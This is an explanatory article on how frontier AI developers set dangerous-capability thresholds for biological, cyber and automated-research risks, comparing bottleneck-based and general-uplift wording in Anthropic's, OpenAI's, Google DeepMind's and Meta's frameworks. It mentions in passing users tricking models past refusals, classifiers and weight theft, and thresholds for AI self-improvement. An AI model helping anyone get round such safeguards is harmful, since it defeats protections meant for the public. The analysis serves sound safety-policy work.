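# Bottleneck analysis as a basis for dangerous-capability thresholds for AI

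## Capability thresholds, uplift and bottlenecks

A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer commits to stronger safeguards or further assessment. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models publish their thresholds in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Most of these thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that act and do research without human direction. Bottleneck analysis is one way to decide where to set a threshold. Analysts identify the scarcest input needed to cause a catastrophe, such as the know-how of a few experts, and tie the threshold to a model's ability to supply it. The main alternative is to tie the threshold to how much a model helps overall.

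Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023, and sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most frameworks use capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in nine developers' policies when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The choice between the two approaches has recently become a practical one. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the new threshold depends on whether a system can replace scarce human expertise.

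### Setting a threshold before the model exists

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, treats a threshold as the "if" in an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not easily get that help from it. Under Anthropic's definition, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reaching a threshold signals a meaningful rise in risk if a company's existing safeguards stay as they are.

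Developers set thresholds early partly because the safeguards are slow to build. A company may need to stop users from tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse, which no developer can yet do reliably. It may also need to stop a determined state from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would give the thief the whole model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that such preparation can take significant resources and lead time. Karnofsky sees no need for an if-then commitment where a safeguard is quick and cheap, since the developer can just adopt it.

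A company with a finished model and a launch date also has strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes this argument for limits on risk. The argument also applies to limits on capability, at least where their wording leaves little room for dispute later.

Crossing a threshold does not automatically block a release. In the usual arrangement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the developer examines the model more closely, adds safeguards, and then judges whether the model with those safeguards is safe enough to deploy or train further. Developers also act before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could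 not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A threshold's wording therefore affects developers well before any model crosses it, because it determines what they have to rule out.

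### Why every threshold rests on a proxy

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards in other fields define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A threshold for AI could in principle use the same terms. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work to that figure because they understand how aircraft fail and have the data. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle a release decision. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

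Some regulators use a much cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act applies stricter requirements to general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Computation is easy to measure, but a small model may have a dangerous ability that a larger one lacks. Capability is more closely related to harm than computation is, and it is easier to measure than risk.

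Karnofsky describes the experiment that would come nearest to measuring how much a model helps people cause harm. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without deep expertise, ask them to produce and release a weapon, give some of them the model, and compare their success with that of a control group. Because running this experiment would mean making and releasing the weapon, researchers instead use stand-ins, such as harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or written questions about the field.

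A threshold therefore uses a safe task as a proxy for a dangerous ability, and that ability as a proxy for risk. Either proxy can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* points out that the organisers of a study provide a workplace, materials and a clear goal, which removes obstacles a real attacker would face. This biases the result towards overstating the danger. A reassuring result may also be wrong, if the study had too few participants to reveal an effect or if a slightly different scenario would have produced a different result. Risk also depends on how many people would attempt the harm, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues think that companies have looked mostly at whether a capability could lead to disaster and too little at how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be.

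### Uplift needs an actor, a task and a baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success with the baseline)

A controlled trial estimates uplift by comparing the performance of a group given the model with that of a group without it. The result means little unless the researchers specify the type of actor, the task, and the tools the actor would use without the model.

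Companies differ on which actors they consider when measuring uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds full agreement among member companies only on the importance of measuring novice uplift, meaning help to people with little scientific training. Several companies also watch for expert uplift, meaning help to trained specialists or well-resourced teams. A model can provide one without the other. For example, an explanation of the basics may help a beginner a great deal but not a specialist, while a specialist may benefit from design suggestions that a beginner could not use.

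Uplift may be on any task, from answering questions about a subject to completing a long project, and uplift on one part of a project does not guarantee uplift on the whole. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that better information may not be enough where an actor also needs facilities and materials, so it treats its consensus threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or safeguards.

Choosing the baseline is the hardest part of measuring uplift. Suppose a novice succeeds at some task 10% of the time using the online resources of 2023, 25% of the time using other AI tools available by 2026, and 30% of the time using a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2023 baseline but only 5 over the existing tools. If each later model adds another 5 points, no single release looks alarming even though the novice becomes steadily more capable, a problem the Frontier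 Model Forum calls "risk creep". Using a fixed year as the baseline avoids this problem, but it ignores changes in the wider world and may hold back a careful developer whose competitors have already released something similar. Companies have chosen different baselines, so two of them could report different uplift for the same model even if they agree on the facts.

Published thresholds mostly describe uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and give no number, so the developer has to judge how much uplift is too much.

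### Harm pathways and bottlenecks

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps an actor must complete to cause a given catastrophe. Developers map these pathways through threat modelling, in which they work with outside experts to identify who might misuse a model, for what purpose and how. A bottleneck is the input or stage that most limits a given actor's success on a harm pathway at a given time. Money, equipment or skill can be a bottleneck. A frequently proposed bottleneck is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain through practice or by working with those who have it.

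The definition includes the words "for a given actor at a given time" because the bottleneck depends on who is attempting the pathway and when. In a pathway with stages A, B and C, a lone novice may never get past A, while a state programme with trained staff passes A easily and struggles at C. A model that helps only with A could greatly improve the novice's chances at that stage without helping the state programme. The bottleneck also moves as equipment gets cheaper or controls get tighter. Karnofsky accepts that good enough restrictions on key materials and technologies might contain a risk that an AI model would otherwise create, so the same model could be dangerous in one decade and tolerable in another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise expects developers to revise their thresholds as society adapts to more capable AI.

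Relaxing the constraint at one stage can make another stage the bottleneck, which is called a bottleneck shift. Removing a bottleneck may therefore increase an actor's success a lot or very little, depending on how limiting the next constraint is.

### Two ways of writing a threshold

A model crosses a general-uplift threshold when it significantly helps an actor at any stage, and a bottleneck threshold when it supplies or replaces a named scarce input.

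A restaurant illustrates the difference. Its staff can prepare ingredients for 100 dinners a night and serve 70, but only one trained chef can cook the main dishes, and the chef manages 40, so the restaurant sells 40 dinners. The owner buys a tool that speeds up chopping, ordering and table service. Nearly everyone's work gets easier, but the restaurant still sells 40 dinners. A different tool guides an ordinary cook through the chef's dishes, to the chef's standard, and raises cooking capacity to 90. The restaurant now sells 70 dinners, and table service has become the bottleneck.

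A rule about tools that "significantly help the kitchen" would probably cover both purchases, while a rule about tools that can replace the chef would cover only the cooking tool. If the owner measures help by dinners sold, the chopping tool provides no uplift, and both rules cover only the cooking tool. The rules give different results when the owner can measure only the separate stages, such as how fast the staff chop. AI developers are mostly in that position, because they cannot observe the end of a harm pathway.

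The argument for a bottleneck threshold is that it excludes help that does not affect the outcome. Developers do not have to impose costly safeguards on a model that only makes the easy stages easier, and testers know what to look for.

The argument for a general-uplift threshold is that it does not depend on identifying the right constraint. The restaurant's owner could be wrong to think the chef is the bottleneck. The chef may cook only 40 dinners because ordering takes up the whole afternoon. If so, the ordering tool would raise sales without replacing anybody.

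The wording of a threshold is separate from the test a developer uses to apply it. A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has a specific ability that experts believe would remove a bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such assessments even for a general-uplift threshold, because an actor who cannot succeed without a certain ability will still fail if the model does not provide it, however much the model helps with other steps. This reasoning holds only if the ability is indispensable. The Forum concedes that experts may misidentify the bottleneck, and a model that fails the assessment may then help in ways that nobody has examined. Two models might also together provide an ability that neither provides alone. A threat simulation, which runs a safe stand-in for a large part of a harm pathway from end to end, does not require experts to identify the right bottleneck beforehand,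 but it takes far more resources and still only approximates the real pathway.

Several kinds of evidence can inform the choice between the two thresholds. Histories of weapons programmes can show what held real teams back under the conditions of their time. Interviews and field studies can show how much know-how can be passed on in writing. Controlled trials measure uplift directly, but only for the people, tasks and models in the trial. Observational data from fields where one constraint has already eased can show whether output rose or another constraint limited it. Test results show what a model can do on its own, which may differ from what a person would achieve with it. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from any of this evidence, developers have to rely on expert estimates, and experts can all make the same mistake.

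## What published thresholds say

Most published capability thresholds are defined by significant help to some actor and do not specify a scarce input. The main exception is Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is nearly another. The exact wording also matters outside the companies, because safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

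### Two thresholds in one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to use it. This is a general-uplift threshold, and Anthropic does not specify which of a novice's many difficulties the model has to solve.

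CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic sees as the main obstacle to developing them at present. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could do the whole job, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. CB-2 is a bottleneck threshold, at least in its first sentence, because it names a scarce input. The threshold is in the right place only if scarce expertise is in fact the main obstacle. Anthropic repeats this premise in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, where it describes rare expert talent as "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons".

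The two thresholds lead to different safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic maintains protections that include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls for trusted users, continual testing for ways around the classifiers, and security for the model's weights. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying pathways, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early.

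Anthropic also publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For CB-2, these would probably mean security at about level four on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That level should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

The industry recommendation for CB-2 again uses the language of general uplift. Each developer should show convincingly that its model, whether used or stolen, will not make threat actors "significantly more likely" to cause this kind of catastrophe. Anthropic thus uses scarce expertise to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the overall likelihood of harm to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. A mistake about the bottleneck would undermine the first decision, and a model that never crosses CB-2 is never assessed for the overall likelihood of harm.

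### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a higher threshold for these weapons on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy, to cover models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. A year later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) referred to "threat actors" in general, with moderately resourced, expert-backed teams as the example, and required that a model "significantly help" them. Version 3.2, at the end of April 2026, dealt with outside review of the company's risk reports and did not change the threshold.

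Version 3.3 added the language about scarce expertise on 26 May 2026. Version 3.4 made five changes, none to this threshold. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

| | Version 3.1 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce expertise |
| Who uses it | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
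| What the work is | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole job, from design to deployment |
| Baseline | None in the text | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The only reason the changelog gives for the revision is to "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and said its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the change under the heading of an "updated threshold".

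Two posts on the forum LessWrong reject the word "clarification". *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* treats the change as a revision that raises the threshold, and *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and says the change weakens the policy. Both are right that the new threshold requires more ability, because replacing a world-leading specialist is much harder than significantly helping a team that already has expert backing.

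"Strictly" goes too far, though, because the revision counts fewer kinds of help but also lowers the scale of harm required. A model that could take a team through the whole development of a novel weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required damage far beyond COVID-19.

This also limits Anthropic's assurance about its past arguments. Arguments that a model lacked the necessary scientific ability, like those Anthropic used to clear Claude Mythos Preview, still apply under the new wording, but an argument that the resulting weapon would be no worse than COVID-19 would not. The assurance also does not cover a future model that significantly helps a team without replacing its specialist. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* recommends that Anthropic announce publicly if Opus 4.8 crosses the old threshold but not the new one.

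Anthropic has not explained its reasoning at length, but its system card suggests one reason. By May 2026 its models could provide information that "may save even experts in these domains substantial time". A threshold based on significant help to expert-backed teams is hard to apply to such models, because almost anything useful to a working biologist might count. Whether a model can substitute for a specialist is a more definite standard, and it separates models that speed up reading from those that change who can build a weapon. The LessWrong critique accepts that someone might reasonably take this position, but still considers the new bar too high.

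### What a model must do to cross the new threshold

Anthropic gives its hypothetical team millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, to match what real threat actors might plausibly have. These resources make the threshold easier to cross, because the model has less to supply. They also separate expertise from the other constraints, because the team has money and competent scientists but no world-leading specialist. A model that could take a poorer group through the same work would also cross the threshold, since the richer team could use it at least as effectively.

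A footnote puts the "small number" of specialists in the hundreds. The model has to remove the need to recruit one of these several hundred people, but it does not have to match the best scientist in the world. The size of the pool matters because a team with millions of dollars could probably hire one of ten thousand qualified people, and a model that replaced such a person would save the team some money and trouble. If only a few hundred people are qualified and most would refuse, the team may be unable to recruit one no matter how much it offered. The footnote gives no source for the figure and does not identify the specialists' fields, so an outsider could not check it.

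*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* expresses doubt that the work needs such rare expertise, and suggests that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. If that is right, then on a strict reading no model could cross the threshold, however much it helped, because the threshold covers only work that would otherwise *require* a world-leading specialist. A looser reading would compare the model with whatever expertise the work does require, but then the figure of hundreds would have no role.

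The footnote sets the baseline as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year prevents the "risk creep" described earlier. If other companies' tools had already made the specialist unnecessary by 2026, a new Anthropic model with the same ability would still cross the threshold. The fixed baseline fits awkwardly with the threshold's first sentence, which refers to the expertise that is *currently* the primary barrier. Once widely available models can do the specialist's work, expertise is no longer the primary barrier. The footnote suggests that Anthropic would use the 2023 baseline, but the policy does not settle the question.

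The condition that the team could do the whole job end to end changes what the threshold requires. Anthropic introduces it with "that is", as if it restated the sentence about substituting for expertise, but the two are equivalent only if the team lacks nothing but expertise.

Suppose a pathway has stages A, B and C, and A requires a specialist. A model does the specialist's work perfectly, but the team fails at C for an unrelated reason. The model satisfies the first sentence because it has substituted for the scarce expertise, but it does not satisfy the second because the team has not completed the job. Another model might be worse than the specialist at A but help so much at B and C that the team can recover from its mistakes and finish. That model satisfies the second sentence but not the first, because it has not replaced the specialist.

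CB-2 is therefore a hybrid. It names a bottleneck, as a bottleneck threshold does, but it also describes success on the whole pathway, which is closer to the outcome a general-uplift threshold is meant to capture. The end-to-end condition keeps a developer from imposing heavy safeguards just because a model removed a barrier that turned out not to matter. It also creates a risk, because if the team fails only at C, and C later becomes easier for reasons unrelated to AI, the same model becomes dangerous. The LessWrong critique also questions whether a model needs to support the job from end to end to be dangerous, since a team may manage some of the stages itself. CB-2's wording partly allows for this, because it requires the team, using the model, to complete the work.

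The next table applies both wordings to some imaginary models. In the first three rows, the weapon would be far more damaging than COVID-19.

| What the model does for a well-resourced team | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly speeds up a team that already has a specialist | Crosses | Does not cross |
| Helps at every stage, but the team still cannot finish | Arguably crosses | Does not cross |
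| Does the specialist's work, but the team fails at another stage | Arguably crosses | Unclear |
| Takes a team with no specialist through the whole job, with harm comparable to COVID-19 | Does not cross | Crosses |
| Takes a team with no specialist through the whole job, with harm far beyond COVID-19 | Crosses | Crosses |

The first row is probably the most important omission. A state programme that already employs the right people gains nothing from a substitute for them, but it might gain a lot from finishing years earlier or pursuing several designs at once. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to actors who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but says it is uncertain how far the model might accelerate actors "with existing expertise". That uncertainty would have been directly relevant to whether the model had crossed the threshold under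 the old wording, but it is not relevant under the new wording.

The same system card fits poorly with the idea of a single primary barrier. Anthropic writes that the processes it evaluates "frequently have many bottleneck steps", and that novel weapons add the difficulties of ordinary research and development to those of known weapons. It also lists tacit laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and acquisition problems among the factors that make real-world risk hard to quantify. These remarks are consistent with the threshold, since one barrier can be the highest of several, but they support the LessWrong critique's complaint that many barriers together form a defence in depth, so that a model could raise the risk by lowering several of them without replacing a specialist.

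### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic handles the same problem differently where it can observe the output. Its policy has a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now the company assesses only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five, or if AI progress as a whole accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

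Dramatic acceleration means at least a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". This is a bottleneck argument, because a laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast may spend longer waiting for computing power.

In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the rate of progress only with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. Version 3.4 adds a comparison with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without such a contribution, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year, and other constraints would by now have cut this to 5, but AI research tools have kept it at 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools, which meets the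 speed condition in version 3.1. But it is no faster than it used to be, so it does not meet the condition in version 3.4. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall rate may well stay steady. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The revision moved this threshold away from uplift and towards results, so large uplift does not count if another constraint keeps it from improving results. Anthropic can take that approach because it sees the pace of AI progress from one model to the next. It has no such record for weapons, so it still has to rely on judgement to decide whether a team could complete the job under CB-2.

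### OpenAI's thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, enough for them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1. Both are general-uplift thresholds, in line with the Frontier Model Forum's consensus on novice uplift.

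OpenAI's wording is somewhat narrower than CB-1 because the help must *enable* the novice. A model that gets novices through the early stages faster and leaves them stuck at a later one has helped them, perhaps significantly, but has not enabled them to create anything. OpenAI's threshold excludes such a model without naming the stage where novices get stuck, so it still works if experts are wrong about the bottleneck, provided the tests cover enough of the pathway to show whether novices would succeed.

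OpenAI measures novice uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so the help a novice gets from any modern chatbot counts as uplift. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2 includes GPT-4, which was released that March. An earlier baseline is more cautious but harder to reproduce. Researchers can keep chatbots away from a control group, but they cannot easily give it the internet of 2021, because search engines now show AI summaries and many web pages contain AI text.

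OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or one that, when connected to the right equipment, could do the full job with no human involvement. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a model that takes the place of a missing expert, whereas OpenAI's wording on experts concerns a model that enables an expert to do something they could not do before. A model that worked only when used by a leading specialist could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing CB-2. A model that replaced the specialist for a team of ordinary PhDs would clearly cross CB-2, but whether it crossed OpenAI's threshold would depend on whether those PhDs count as experts. Neither wording clearly covers a model that only speeds up an expert who could have done the work anyway.

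For cyberattacks, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations. The two examples it gives are automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful to attackers. Both point to skilled human labour as the bottleneck, though the definition doesn't name a scarce input the way CB-2 does.

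Skilled attackers can already break into well-defended systems, but the number of attacks is limited by how many such people there are and how much time they have. A model can therefore cross the cyber threshold without making any new kind of attack possible. For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic is concerned with whether a team can succeed at all.

OpenAI's wording refers to a model that "removes" a bottleneck, but a bottleneck can also loosen by degrees. If each operation takes a specialist three days, a group's specialists might manage 10 operations a month. A model that cuts this to one day would let them run 30, although every operation would still need a specialist. This model would easily meet a general-uplift threshold. Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on whether loosening a bottleneck this much counts as removing it. Anthropic's "functionally substitute" raises the same difficulty,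 since a model might do four-fifths of a specialist's work, but a team that cannot hire a specialist would still need one for the rest.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind uses bottleneck reasoning to find its thresholds, although it mostly leaves bottlenecks out of the final wording. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It then sets each threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. A model that lacks any one of these capabilities falls below the threshold, as it would in a bottleneck assessment.

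A minimal set of capabilities describes what the model needs, so it does not identify a bottleneck, which depends on what the actor lacks. If an indispensable ability is also easy to find elsewhere, such as in a textbook or a commercial service, a model that provides it changes little. To identify a bottleneck, a developer has to say who the actor is and what they already have. In the September 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind does this for CBRN weapons with a general-uplift threshold, which is met when the model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is a broad measure that would include faster work, more attempts and small gains at many stages. This standard is also the hardest of these to test because it requires an estimate of risk, which capability thresholds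 were supposed to make unnecessary.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts with the catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent, then describes threat scenarios that could produce them. A model poses "critical" risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and "high" risk if it provides significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it. The "high" category is thus a general-uplift threshold. The "critical" category resembles the end-to-end condition in CB-2 but doesn't refer to scarce expertise.

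Meta has to think of the scenario but does not have to identify the bottleneck in it, since any model that makes the difference between failure and success will qualify. If a model opened a route missing from the list, Meta would not assess the model against that route, just as a bottleneck threshold leaves out any barrier that nobody named. The word "uniquely" adds a further limit. If two companies release models with the same dangerous ability, neither is unique, and the company that releases second can argue that its model adds nothing. The second company could not argue this under a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 or Anthropic's 2023.

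### Specialised biological tools

All of these thresholds apply to the companies' own models, which are mostly general-purpose. Scientists also use biological AI tools trained on data such as protein sequences. Many of these tools come from university groups that have no safety framework. In December 2026 RAND published "if-then" thresholds for biological AI tools, extending the kind of commitment that Karnofsky described for general-purpose models.

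The companies' thresholds would fit such tools badly. A novice may be unable to operate a specialised tool, so even a powerful one might not meet a novice-uplift threshold. It probably wouldn't meet CB-2 either, because a tool that performs one narrow task does not replace a specialist's judgement over a whole project. Yet a general-purpose model might operate the tool for a novice, and the model and tool together could then do what neither could do alone. Anthropic's wording can cover this case in principle, since a team "using the model" may also use other software, but this works in practice only if testers give the model the tools that a real team would have.

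## Theory: when the scarcest input decides the outcome

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on one scarce input, while most other published thresholds count significant help at any stage. How the stages of a harm pathway combine determines which kind of threshold covers the dangerous models. A developer can ignore a model's help with other inputs if the scarcest one alone determines the outcome. But if every stage contributes, a model can greatly raise an actor's chances of success without removing any bottleneck.

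### The minimum rule

In 1840 the German scientist Carl Sprengel proposed that the scarcest nutrient in the soil limits how much a crop can grow. The chemist Justus von Liebig later made the idea famous as the law of the minimum. A field that is short of phosphorus yields no more wheat when the farmer adds nitrogen. The economist Wassily Leontief applied the same rule to industry:

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

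Here x is the available amount of each input, and a is the amount that one unit of output requires. A workshop with 10 frames and 12 wheels can build min(10/1, 12/2) = 6 bicycles, and adding more frames would not increase that number.

The restaurant described earlier also follows this rule. Its inputs allow 100, 40 and 70 dinners, so it sells 40. A bottleneck threshold suits this case perfectly, as long as the owner knows which input allows the fewest dinners.

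Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a school of management he introduced in his 1984 novel *The Goal*, is built on the minimum rule. A manager finds the constraint, gets as much as possible out of it, adjusts the rest of the factory to it, and then expands it. The manager then repeats the process, because the constraint may have moved. A threshold that names a constraint needs to be re-examined for the same reason. In a factory, managers can see unfinished work pile up in front of the new constraint, but AI developers have nothing similar to look at.

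Even in biology the minimum rule is only partly right. Oceanographers test it by adding nutrients to seawater and measuring how much the phytoplankton (microscopic algae) grow. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) compiled these experiments from around the world. Nitrogen was the main limit in 39% of them and iron in 32%, and the two limited growth together in another 9%. Average growth also rose with the number of nutrients added, from 0.20 per day with one nutrient to 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three, although warmer water in some experiments explains part of this trend.

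Browning and Moore also checked whether water chemistry could have predicted the limiting nutrient. The prediction was right in 73.6% of cases and plainly wrong in only one experiment. Most of the remaining cases had two limits at once or none among the nutrients tested. So the ocean usually has a single bottleneck and scientists can usually find it, but they have the advantage of being able to measure the nutrients and run the experiment. Where two nutrients are jointly limiting, adding either alone may do nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. A bottleneck assessment that tests a single ability could fail in the same way if the actor lacks two things.

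*Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus* (Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke, 2011) fitted four models to the growth of one algal species in the laboratory. A model in which both nutrients limited growth independently fitted better than Liebig's rule.

### The product rule

A single attempt at something difficult can fail at any of several points. If an actor must pass every stage, the chance of success is a product:

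P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing a stage, given that the actor has passed all the earlier ones. Doubling any p doubles P, the overall chance of success. The stage with the lowest p matters most only because it has the most room to improve. Raising a stage's p to 1 multiplies P by 1/p, so P doubles if the stage had a 50% chance and rises 50-fold if it had a 2% chance.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used a product of this kind to explain why small differences in skill can produce large differences in income. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model, each worker's skill is the share of the output's maximum value that survives that worker's task, and the shares multiply. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes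 independently and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. The second assumption resembles Anthropic's premise that a team of recent PhDs cannot make up for a missing world-leading specialist.

Whether a bottleneck threshold works under the product rule depends on the numbers. Suppose a team has a 0.9 chance of passing stage A, 0.8 at B and 0.02 at C:

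0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0144, or 1.44%

A model that raises the success probability of stage C to 0.5 lifts overall success to 36%, a 25-fold increase. A model that perfects B lifts it to only 1.8%, a 1.25-fold increase, and perfecting both A and B lifts it to only 2%. The product rule behaves almost like the minimum rule here because one stage is very likely to fail and the others are very likely to succeed. A threshold tied to C would catch the model that greatly increases overall success.

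Now suppose a pathway has four stages and the team has a 0.3 chance at each:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81%

A model that raises the chance of success at each of four stages from 0.3 to 0.6 lifts overall success from 0.81% to 12.96%, a 16-fold increase. The team still fails at each stage 40% of the time, so the model has not removed any bottleneck. A model that perfected one stage and left the others unchanged would raise overall success only to 2.7%. A bottleneck threshold would probably miss the first model, which is the more dangerous of the two, while a general-uplift threshold could catch it if testers looked at the whole pathway. Even smaller gains can add up in the same way. A model that makes success 10% more likely at each of ten stages raises the overall chance about 2.6-fold, though no single test result would look alarming.

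The product rule also affects which actors a developer should worry about. In Kremer's model, improving one task is worth more when the other tasks are likely to be done well. A weaker team might have a 0.1 chance of succeeding at A, 0.1 at B and 0.02 at C. Raising C to 0.5 again multiplies the overall chance of success by 25, but only from 0.02% to 0.5%. The absolute gain is about half a percentage point for this team and nearly 35 points for the stronger one. This supports Anthropic's decision to write CB-2 around a well-resourced team, because such a team gains most from a substitute for its one missing specialist.

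The choice between the two rules depends on what the pathway produces. The minimum rule suits OpenAI's cyber threshold because the slowest stage sets how many operations a group can complete. The product rule suits Anthropic's CB-2 threshold better because it gives the chance that a team succeeds at all. CB-2 therefore needs the extra assumption that the team's chances are poor wherever it needs the specialist and good everywhere else. The team's money and trained staff make this more plausible but don't guarantee it.

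### How a bottleneck shifts

The next table extends the first example to show what happens as a bottleneck eases. A stays at 0.9 and B at 0.8 while C improves. Gains are in percentage points of overall success.

| Chance at C | Overall success | Gain from perfecting B | Gain from perfecting C | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.44% | 0.36 | 70.56 | C |
| 0.5 | 36% | 9 | 36 | C |
| 0.8 | 57.6% | 14.4 | 14.4 | B and C equally |
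| 0.95 | 68.4% | 17.1 | 3.6 | B |

The bottleneck does not shift until C passes 0.8. When C reaches 0.5, overall success has already increased 25-fold, but C still limits the team most. A developer who waited for the bottleneck to shift, or for the model to solve C completely, would therefore wait too long.

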